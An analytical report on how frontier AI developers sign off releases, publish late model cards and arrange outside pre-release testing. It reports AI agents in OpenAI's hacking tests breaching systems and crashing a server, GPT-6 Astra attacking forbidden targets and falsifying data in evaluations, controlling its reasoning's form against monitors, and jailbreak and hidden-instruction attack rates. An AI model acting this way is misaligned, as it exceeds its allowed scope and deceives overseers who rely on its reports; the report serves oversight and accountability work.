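Who makes the decision matters more when the evidence is less clear. Almost all honest readers of the results would agree about a model that scores far below a threshold, but they might disagree about one that scores close to it. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published a version of the Opus 4.6 report. Its published conclusion about the threshold doesn't show whether anyone inside the company disagreed.

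### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google said that when a model reached an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the response plan. Its examples were Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A model that had reached a critical capability level could go on general release only if the appropriate body first found the safety case adequate. In September 2025 Google extended this kind of review to some large-scale internal uses.

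On paper, this arrangement is stronger than OpenAI's because the councils approve plans as well as advise on them. But Google offered the three councils only as examples, so an outsider can't tell which of them had to approve a particular model. Their members are also insiders. For example, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has led the AGI Safety Council.

Microsoft's 2025 framework gives the final decision on its own frontier models to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates, who receive the test results and a recommendation. For OpenAI's models, the two companies set up a Deployment Safety Board with members from both, which had to approve releases by either company above a certain level of capability. A joint board has an advantage over a purely internal one because each company has some reason to check the other, though both also stood to profit from the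 same launches.

| Body | What it sees | What it can do | Who chooses its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Advise | OpenAI's leadership |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Reports and information it asks for | Require safeguards or halt a release | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, with the chief executive (2025 policy) | Capability and safeguards reports | Decide | The company |
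| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Regular briefings and Risk Reports | Request outside review, approve reviewers, select directors | The existing trustees |
| Google DeepMind's councils (2025 framework) | Response plans and safety cases | Approve | Google |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board | Planned releases of the most capable models | Approve | The two companies |

None of these arrangements includes a general promise to publish the date of each sign-off. Outsiders usually learn the release date and some of the reasoning, and have to infer that the sign-off came before the release.

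### What OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest formal power in the table, which comes partly from agreements with two state governments. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, the chief scientist and the head of security, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Some members were therefore overseeing their own safety decisions. In September 2024, OpenAI turned the committee into one made up of outside directors, chaired by Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor.

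In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups that see the restructuring as a loss for the public, examines OpenAI's record on each of them. The concessions that matter most for sign-off are these:

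| What OpenAI agreed to | What the critics had found by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests | The rule is in the company's charter, but recent incidents raise doubts about whether directors follow it |
| The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has a right of approval over the company's safety and security actions | OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions it covers |
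| The committee can require safeguards and halt releases | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay |
| The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board and can observe the company's board meetings | Kolter is still chair and presumably attends |
| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026 | OpenAI had not named one, and the two directors who joined in July sit on both boards |
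| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs, free of charge | There is no public sign of staff assigned to oversight |

Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI is the best public evidence that an oversight body has delayed a frontier model. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, had held up other releases by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. The public might not have learned of the delays without the lawsuit, and it still doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what changed in the meantime.

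The critics have good reason to doubt the committee's capacity. Its members are part-time directors, and all of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sit on the board of the company they oversee. The two newest directors run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. A committee with no staff of its own depends on the company for facts and analysis, and can halt a release only if it learns of a problem in time.

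Not For Private Gain also cites testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". This evidence is weaker because Taylor was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, and we can infer little from his answer about how seriously the committee takes oversight.

The Hugging Face breach exposed a gap in oversight that more staff alone would not close. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's own tests, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about any of this. The advisory group's reports are mainly about deployments,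 so a decision to keep a test running can be made well below the level of either body. OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the investigation after the harm had occurred.

Critics have also faulted OpenAI for leaving its Preparedness Framework unchanged since April 2025. The text still doesn't mention the committee's power to require safeguards. OpenAI promised only to "review and potentially update" the framework at least once a year, so the lack of changes doesn't prove that it skipped the review.

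A more serious objection is that the separate framework OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European law gives the advisory group a smaller role. It mentions the group's recommendations but not its responsibility for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold or whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach, and the newer one refers readers to it for details of how the company governs deployment, so the advisory group keeps its job as a matter of company policy. Critics worry that a company is more likely to abandon duties that appear only in its voluntary policy. The newer framework does give the board committee one useful role, since OpenAI must show the committee any significant changes to the framework and publish them with reasons within 30 days.

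### Three cases

The earliest well-documented failure of sign-off involved the joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that Bing had included some results from an early version of the model in small tests that the board had not reviewed beforehand.

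The approval should have come before the tests, whether or not the tests hurt anyone. The board also wasn't properly informed. Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing approval only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. According to the same account, Altman had told directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found approval for only one. She could check the claim because there was a written record, but she had to ask to see it.

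The second case concerns the time allowed for testing. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later the *Washington Post* reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date, and that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the team had completed the tests but that this was not the best way to do them.

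By that account, the tests came before the release, so a reviewer checking only dates would find nothing wrong. The problem was that the launch was already planned, and a bad result would have meant cancelling it. Outside red teamers had several months to attack earlier versions of GPT-4o, which makes the final week less alarming, but their work did not replace the company's own decision on whether the finished model was safe. A reviewer would therefore want to know when the company set the launch date as well as when it received the results. If the launch date came first, the reviewer should ask whether anyone had the authority to move it and whether there was time to repeat a test that gave a surprising result.

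Anthropic reported the third case itself. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It explained that the teams had used the extra time to get better results. It also listed three other shortfalls:

- It had replaced the test of autonomy named in the policy with another one, without updating the policy.
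- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy called for.

The missing techniques could have mattered more than the late tests, which are remembered in the history of safety frameworks because lateness is easy to count. The three-day delay added about 3% to a three-month interval, but a test that fails to bring out a model's full ability could miss a dangerous skill altogether. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk and that the tests were unlikely to have badly underestimated the models.

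Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing that it missed the deadline, since no outsider had the records needed to force the disclosure. But Anthropic also judged its own lapse harmless and then lengthened the interval. An independent reviewer could have assessed whether its reasons were good.

### Can insiders certify themselves?

The argument against relying on insiders is that borderline decisions will tend to favour launching, even if everyone involved is sincere. A company gains revenue and prestige by launching early, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside it. The staff who assess the model depend on the company for their pay and promotion, and the standard they apply, such as whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, leaves room for judgment. The pressure to launch grows as the time between launches shrinks. According to an OpenAI memo quoted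 in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, the demands on safety were increasing and "release cycles have come down greatly".

Staff turnover may weaken the process further. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems, its former head of mission alignment, and a former leader of its safety teams. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. People leave jobs for many reasons, so these departures don't show that anyone overruled the people who left, but they are relevant to whether the advisory group still gets reports from people with enough experience and standing to deliver bad news.

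There is also evidence that insiders can halt work. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most important training and said that its new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research. Toner, who left the board after the attempt to remove Altman in 2023 and has reason to be sceptical, called the pause a positive sign, Axios reported. But the pause followed a public security breach, which made it unusually hard to carry on as before, so it is a poor guide to how the company would respond to a worrying test result that outsiders didn't know about.

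Defenders of internal sign-off can reply that outsiders are too slow and know too little. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI introduced in 2026, the most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An outside panel could not assemble in that time, let alone understand the system. Insiders also know about failed experiments, changes of plan and doubts that never appear in formal reports.

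The argument from speed is stronger than the argument from knowledge, but a release usually takes weeks to prepare, which leaves time for someone else to read the file. Companies can also choose to share what they know. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from a secure environment on its premises. Once outsiders can work there, a company can't easily claim that only its own staff could have checked a decision.

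The other defence of internal sign-off is that it leaves evidence. Someone who signs a statement that the safeguards are sufficient has to take responsibility for it, and a later reviewer can compare the statement with what the signer knew. This works only if the record identifies the exact version of the model, includes the reports the signer read, and gives the times of the decision and the step it permitted. At OpenAI, the record would also need to keep the advisory group's recommendation separate from leadership's decision, so that a reviewer could see any disagreement. Timestamping the whole record on the day of the decision would stop the company from rewriting it after an accident.

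Even a good record has to reach someone whose job doesn't depend on the people who signed it. Under the 2026 guidelines for training, OpenAI would open its safety cases to the board's committee and give auditors enough access to check them, according to Bu. For releases, the company has promised to document the advisory group's reasoning but has not promised to show the full record to anyone outside. A reviewer months later can establish whether the sign-off was honest and in time, and can make the next one more careful, but can't recall a model once someone has stolen its weights.

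## Safety documents published after the release

The public rarely sees the records behind a sign-off. It sees the system card (or model card), in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A card published weeks after the model doesn't by itself show that the safety work was late, though critics often conclude that it was.

### What a card contains and what its date proves

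Researchers proposed the model card in 2019, basing it on the warning labels on food and electronics, according to The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026). Frontier developers' cards now cover much more than a label does. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes the training data and hardware in general terms, compares the model's scores with rivals' scores, and lists intended uses and known weaknesses. It also covers safety tests, safeguards such as filters, and the model's abilities in four areas of severe risk: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, AI research and deception. For each area, Google compares the results with the thresholds in its safety framework.

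Few of these facts have dates. Google names its Responsibility and Safety Council as the body that made the release decisions, but doesn't give the date of any decision or say when it switched on the filters.

A company that publishes a card by launch day commits to an account of its safeguards before most users can find faults in them, and anyone can compare that account with the product. The wording matters more when the card comes later. In its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had carried out safety testing "before launching" the product, and a reviewer could check that order against the company's records. In the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI described a safeguard that it had put in place "as of this writing", which would be true even if xAI had added the safeguard the day before it wrote the card.

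The date printed on a card can also mislead. OpenAI's online card for Deep Research is dated 25 February 2025, but one of its tables describes safeguards using terms from the framework OpenAI adopted that April. Elsewhere the card still describes the older rule, which allowed release only if the remaining risk was "medium" or below. OpenAI probably edited the page later without changing the date. xAI's card for Grok 4 is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025", but TIME reported at the end of that month that xAI had still not released any safety report for the model. Either TIME missed the card or xAI put it online after the date on its first page. An archived copy of the web page would be better evidence than the printed date or TIME's report.

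### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model. It advertised the model as ahead of rivals on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published nothing about its safety tests. Within days it gave access to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because the release was experimental. A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no card. Google had also not answered when they asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, or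 its American counterpart had examined the model. The British institute had tested earlier Gemini models.

The first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six-page card "meager". Among other things, he objected that it left out the results of red teaming, such as attempts to get the model to give instructions for biological weapons. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes a Google spokesperson who replied that any suggestion of a broken commitment was "inaccurate". Google promised a fuller technical report once the final version of the model family was available.

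On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that had detailed results on dangerous capabilities. It mentioned "third-party external testers" for the first time but didn't name them. A longer report followed in late June.

The 9 May version of the card shows that the model released in March had passed Google's alert threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks, though not the critical level in its framework. Google sets its alert thresholds well below the critical levels as a safety margin. It wrote that it was "putting in place" a response plan, with more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards, but didn't say when it had found out that the model had passed the threshold. Either Google knew before 25 March and launched the model while still preparing its response, or it learned afterwards and launched the model before finishing its tests of dangerous capabilities.

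Google's statement of 2 April doesn't show which of these happened. In it, Google named two kinds of testing done before release: development evaluations, which track a model during and after training, and assurance evaluations, which are run by staff outside the model's team. The card lists tests under the safety framework separately from both. Google introduced the two kinds with the word "including", so it may also have run the framework tests before launch, but it didn't say that it had.

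The dispute returned on 29 August, when 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of a "failure to honour" the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit in 2024. Their open letter came out through PauseAI, an activist group. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they asked Google to do three things:

- define deployment as the point when the public can use a model;
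- publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every future release;
- name the government agencies and independent organisations that test each model, with exact dates.

Google answered that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It then told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March. It also named three of its outside testers (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis), but TIME did not report when they had access.

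The institute's late access is more troubling than the late model card. Google could have finished its own tests in time and been slow to write them up, but the institute's findings came too late to affect the decision to launch. Google truthfully replied that the institute had tested the model, but the signatories also wanted to know when.

Whether Google broke its word depends on the promise. At Seoul it promised to assess risks before deployment and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which let it decide whether an outside test was needed. It also promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, but set no specific deadline. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* therefore accuses Google of breaking only the spirit of the promise on risk assessment. The group has a stronger case on a different promise, to explain how governments and other outsiders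 take part in assessing risk. Reporters asked Google about this in early April, and it took almost five months to give a clear answer.

### Deep Research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI had already published a late card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. It launched the tool on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan (OpenAI, *Introducing deep research*, 2025). It published the card 23 days later, on the same day that it was extending the tool to its $20-a-month subscribers (Willison, 2025).

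In the card, OpenAI said that it had completed safety tests, evaluations under its framework and governance reviews before the Pro launch, then did further testing before it widened access. If that is accurate, the required tests were on time, but the card came too late for the first group of users. The delay mattered because OpenAI rated the product "medium" in all four of its risk categories, the highest rating at which its rules then allowed a release, and paying customers had no way to know this for more than three weeks.

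OpenAI decided not to publish a card for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. This argument has some merit, since if a company has tested a stronger model and found it below a threshold, a weaker one is probably below it too. But OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, the model many businesses were using, and tests of o3 would not show how well GPT-4.1's own safeguards worked. Jurinčić, a researcher whose team at the security firm SplxAI had tested GPT-4.1, told CyberScoop that he expected many businesses to switch to it from GPT-4o. He also saw less of a difference than OpenAI did between testing a frontier model and testing a modified one.

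xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a card. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who advises the company, said that it had run tests of dangerous capabilities, but xAI published no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called this "reckless" and asked which tests the company had run and whether it had done them properly, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported.

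The model card, dated 42 days after the launch, reported that the version of Grok 4 on xAI's website answered 71% of questions correctly on a test of practical virology, on which human experts score about 22%. xAI wrote that it had therefore added filters covering biological and chemical weapons to all its products, but did not say when.

There is better evidence that xAI changed part of a different safeguard after launch. Users found that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own on political subjects. When they asked for its surname, it searched the web and answered "MechaHitler", a name from a viral meme about an earlier version of Grok. xAI then announced that it had changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The August card describes such instructions as xAI's main safeguard against deception, political bias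 and similar tendencies. The change is not evidence about the weapons filters, which may have been running from the first day.

The table compares these cases with GPT-5, which had a card on launch day, and Grok 4.5, a 2026 model from the same company as Grok 4.

| Model | Public access | First safety document | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
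| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 (34 to the detailed version) |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned | No end date |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025, by the date on the card | 42 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026, by the date on the card | 6 |

### Is a preview a release?

Doshi defended Google by saying that an experimental rollout is limited, and that the company uses it to collect feedback and improve the model before publishing a model card with the production version. This would be reasonable for a trial with a few hundred chosen testers, since the model might change the following week and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. It does not fit a product open to hundreds of millions of people, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one.

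Google also changed its labels. According to PauseAI, Google's 16 April "Preview" was essentially the same model as the "Experimental" one from March. In the May card, Google retroactively renamed the "Preview" model "Experimental (03-25)". It had published the April card while the model was still a preview, so preview status did not prevent it from writing one. OpenAI also wrote a system card for the GPT-5.6 preview it released in June 2026, before the full launch in July.

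The "preview" label may affect safety review as well as paperwork, because Google's February 2025 framework tied the safety-case review to general release. If the company didn't count a public preview as general release, the public could use a dangerous model before anyone had approved its safety case. Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the critical levels, so the problem didn't arise, but the cyber alert suggested that a successor might reach one.

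Deep Research is a harder case, because OpenAI did limit access at first. A staged release can be a good safety measure, since problems show up while there are still few users. But anyone with $200 could join the first stage, and OpenAI had no special reason to trust those customers. A sensible definition would date the release from the first day people the company has not individually chosen can use the model, regardless of the price or what the company calls the product. The parliamentarians' definition, public access, is much the same. A company could still gather feedback through a private trial before its main launch, because the trial would not count as a release.

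### From a late document to a late safeguard

The argument that a late card reveals a late safeguard has four premises:

1. The company published the card after the release.
2. It published the card as soon as the card was ready, so the card was not ready at release.
3. The card was not ready because the safety tests were unfinished.
4. If the tests were unfinished, a required safeguard was not yet working.

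Anyone can check premise 1 by comparing the dates of the document and the release, provided the two sides agree on what counts as a release. Premise 2 is much less secure, because a company may hold back a finished document for legal review, to avoid helping competitors, or because its policy ties publication to a later stage. Bankston thought the late and thin card suggested that Google had not finished its tests, but he allowed that it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding results until all its users had the model.

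Premise 3 can fail even when the card is unfinished, because writing the card also takes time. For example, OpenAI says it tested Deep Research before the launch and published the card afterward, although OpenAI's word is the only evidence for that order.

Premise 4 does not distinguish a safeguard from the evidence that it works. A company can run a filter from the first day before anyone has measured how effective it is, although under a rule like OpenAI's the company could not yet claim to have complied. The premise also depends on the assumption that the rule required a safeguard. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of Google's critical capability levels. If so, the company's framework did not require the extra protections for those levels.

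A card published after the release is still some evidence that the tests were unfinished, but the strength of that evidence depends on the company's habits. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company launched a model before finishing its tests, and that 90% of such launches have a late card. The table shows how much a late card should change an outsider's estimate of that 20% chance. The percentages are invented to show the method.

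| The company's habit when its tests are finished | Chance of a late card when its tests are finished | Chance that its tests were unfinished, given a late card |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always publishes on launch day | 5% | 82% |
| Is sometimes late | 30% | 43% |
| Is almost always late | 95% | 19% |

The middle figure is the chance that the tests were unfinished and the card late (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18) divided by the total chance of a late card (0.18 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42). A late card is alarming if the company usually publishes on time, but it is almost no evidence about the tests if the company always publishes late. A company can therefore make its late cards less suspicious by publishing all of them late.

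Outsiders can therefore learn more from how a company explains the delay than from its length. A company that had finished its tests could publish the headline results the same day, or at least give the test dates. If it had timestamped its test report before launch, it could also prove later that the tests came first. Google could have released a summary during three weeks of public criticism but offered only a general assurance. That is a reason to give the assurance less weight, though it doesn't prove that the tests were late.

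Publishing safety documents late does some harm even if the safeguards were in place before release. For 22 days, people who used Gemini 2.5 Pro and businesses that built on it had no account of its risks, and outside researchers had no results to challenge.

A safety document published on launch day also doesn't prove that the safeguards were fully in place or adequately tested. It may describe a filter that the company has not yet extended to every product, or tests that it rushed through in a single week, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o.

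### The record by late 2026

The worst delays in the table date from 2025. By 2026 the largest developers were routinely writing cards, and California law required a report at launch. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an independent tracker, lists 28 cards from nine developers, including nine from OpenAI and seven from Anthropic, with the newest dating from September 2026. According to the trade publication Forkast, Anthropic has published safety documentation for every model since Claude 2. TIME reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 and other recent OpenAI launches had come with same-day safety reports, but that Deep Research had not when it launched that February.

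xAI, which now does business as SpaceXAI, has the weakest record among the large American developers. It seemed to have improved after Grok 4. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) refers to testing before deployment, and the company also wrote a card for Grok 4.20 in April 2026. Then it launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 without one, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) has the date 14 July. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, argued that the company may have broken California's law by not publishing a report alongside the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*.

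Grok 4.6 was also released without a card, on 12 August. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) called it the second release in a row to lack one, overlooking the card for Grok 4.5. Free Systems has since listed a card for Grok 4.6, so its card also seems to have been published late.

Cards have generally grown longer. Google's grew from six pages to 17 within two weeks in 2025. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outside experts, and its card for GPT-6 Astra runs to about 28,000 words. Meta's card for Llama 4, in April 2025, was an exception and drew the same criticism as Google's first one.

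A document's length is only a rough guide to how much a company discloses about safety. Grok 4's card had seven pages before its references, while Grok 4.5's has about 21. But roughly half of the newer card covers coding, office work and similar skills, and SpaceXAI wrote that its "primary purpose" was to detail the model's capabilities. Reported page counts can also be wrong. *Fortune* counted six pages in Google's first Gemini card and TIME counted eight, so a count from social media is worth checking against the file.

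A long card can still omit something the company promised to include. In September 2026, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra had no risk tiers and no assessment of "loss of control", although the company's governance framework called for both. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. Publishing the cards earlier would not have answered the complaint, which concerns their content.

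Independent indexes also mostly measure content. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gave ten developers an average of 37 points out of 100 in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its summer 2025 index that OpenAI and Anthropic had become more transparent but that every major company still lacked a robust safety strategy. Neither result shows how many days late a card was. Free Systems lists cards by month, which would hide most of the gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro and all of it for Grok 4.5.

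Measuring these gaps properly would take few resources. A tracker could check developers' websites every day, save the first copy of each card with a timestamp, and record when the public could first use the model. It would also need to save later versions. For example, SpaceXAI has published the Grok 4.5 card in two files with the text in a different order, and a reader who finds only one of them can't tell whether it is the version the company published first.

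## Outside testing before launch

Developers write their own system cards, so independent evidence before a launch comes mainly from outside evaluators, which are government institutes and private organisations. The developer usually decides which evaluators get access, which version they test and for how long. "Externally tested" can therefore mean anything from a few days with an early version to sustained attempts to get past the finished model's safeguards.

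### Who gets access, and to what

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments under voluntary agreements. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has had partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. By May 2026 it had renegotiated both and added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says the agreements cover tests before and after a model becomes public. CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by then, but The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* notes that only some were of unreleased models, so the total doesn't show how many models CAISI tested before launch.

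Private evaluators tend to specialise. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete on its own, Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, SecureBio tests biological skills, and Irregular tests hacking. They can't cover everything, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a public model late or not at all because its capacity is limited.

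By default, OpenAI gives outside testers a model meant for release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that they can get deeper access if their question requires it. They may receive an early checkpoint, or a "helpful-only" model that answers any request, however harmful. Some can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This reasoning can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, which its answers alone might not show.

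Even evaluators with deep access rely partly on what the developer tells them. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, it asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of assurances. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. If those answers had been wrong, METR's conclusion would have had weaker support than it appeared to have.

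### The outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by five named organisations and four unnamed companies. Most compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Tester and subject | Access | Main findings | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, behaviour | Chain of thought; simulated networks only | Attacked forbidden targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly; no sabotage of safety research | Covered few kinds of bad behaviour; Astra often suspected a simulation |
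| UK AISI, ease of monitoring | Chain of thought | Without written reasoning, solved maths problems at a level rated 30.9 minutes (Sol: 3.6); controlled the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples (Sol: 48%) | No tests on long tasks with tools; did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors |
| Apollo Research, deception and sabotage | Near-final version for three days, with chain of thought for two | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task (Sol: 36 of 100) | Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence |
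| SecureBio, biological skills | Pre-release and helpful-only versions, filters off | Highest score it had seen on a virology test, 57.8% | Unclear whether Astra's best plan for evading DNA screening would work in practice |
| SecureBio, biological safeguards | Version with safeguards on | Refused 82.9% of requests it should refuse (Sol: 66.2%) and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones (Sol: 99%) | Doesn't show how dangerous the other answers were |
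| Irregular, hacking | Sealed test systems without internet access | Solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges (Sol: 34) | No successful attack on a fully hardened target |
| Gray Swan, hidden malicious instructions | Version with safeguards on | Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases (Sol: 27.0%) | Used a fixed set of 1,810 attacks |
| Four unnamed companies, jailbreaks | Special interface showing which safeguard blocked a request | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria | No names, dates or hours of work |

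A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent.

OpenAI reports no outside test of Astra's ability to speed up AI research, the security of its weights, or the safeguards on its use by OpenAI's own staff. It also reports no outside test of one of the main protections it added for the launch, a new monitor that watches for Astra acting against users' wishes. The card lists no test by METR or CAISI, though a reader has no way to know whether either tested Astra without being listed.

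OpenAI reported less outside testing of the products that followed. On 22 September it added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two smaller models that it rated High for cybersecurity, and listed no outside tests of either. A week later it added another on "dots", agents that run continuously and use Astra. It mentioned outside red-teamers in that appendix but didn't name them.

Outside and internal tests gave different results on whether Astra could break into hardened systems, the question that decided its Critical rating. Irregular, the outside tester, saw no attack succeed against a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts let Astra run with up to 64 helper agents. It took 29 hours to break into a version of a widely used browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 to break into the official release. It also took over a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI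 doesn't say how much time or computing power Irregular used, so the reason for the difference is unclear. A company that relied only on the outside result could have rated Astra too low.

### What a test can establish

Giving outsiders access to a model before launch can support three separate claims: that an outsider tested the model before the public could use it, that the model has a certain ability, and that its safeguards protect the public.

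Checking that a test came before launch requires knowing the exact version tested and, as the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro showed, the date. The Astra card describes the version Apollo tested as near-final and the one SecureBio tested as pre-release, which only partly identifies them. It doesn't date any of the outside tests, so a reader can't tell whether a result arrived a month before the decision to launch or the night before.

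Testers usually want a model's safeguards off when they measure what it can do. With its filters off, Astra's helpful-only version reproduced published biological AI models at 83% of their original performance, compared with 69% for Sol. This kind of test can reveal a serious danger, but it doesn't measure how easily a member of the public could get the same help or whether the safeguards against that danger work.

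Evaluators need the version that users will get, with every safeguard running, to test that protection. UK AISI came close to this with GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. In six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, which works on many different forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI couldn't properly test that version itself. The institute's work showed that an earlier set of safeguards had failed, but the public had to rely on OpenAI for evidence that the new set worked.

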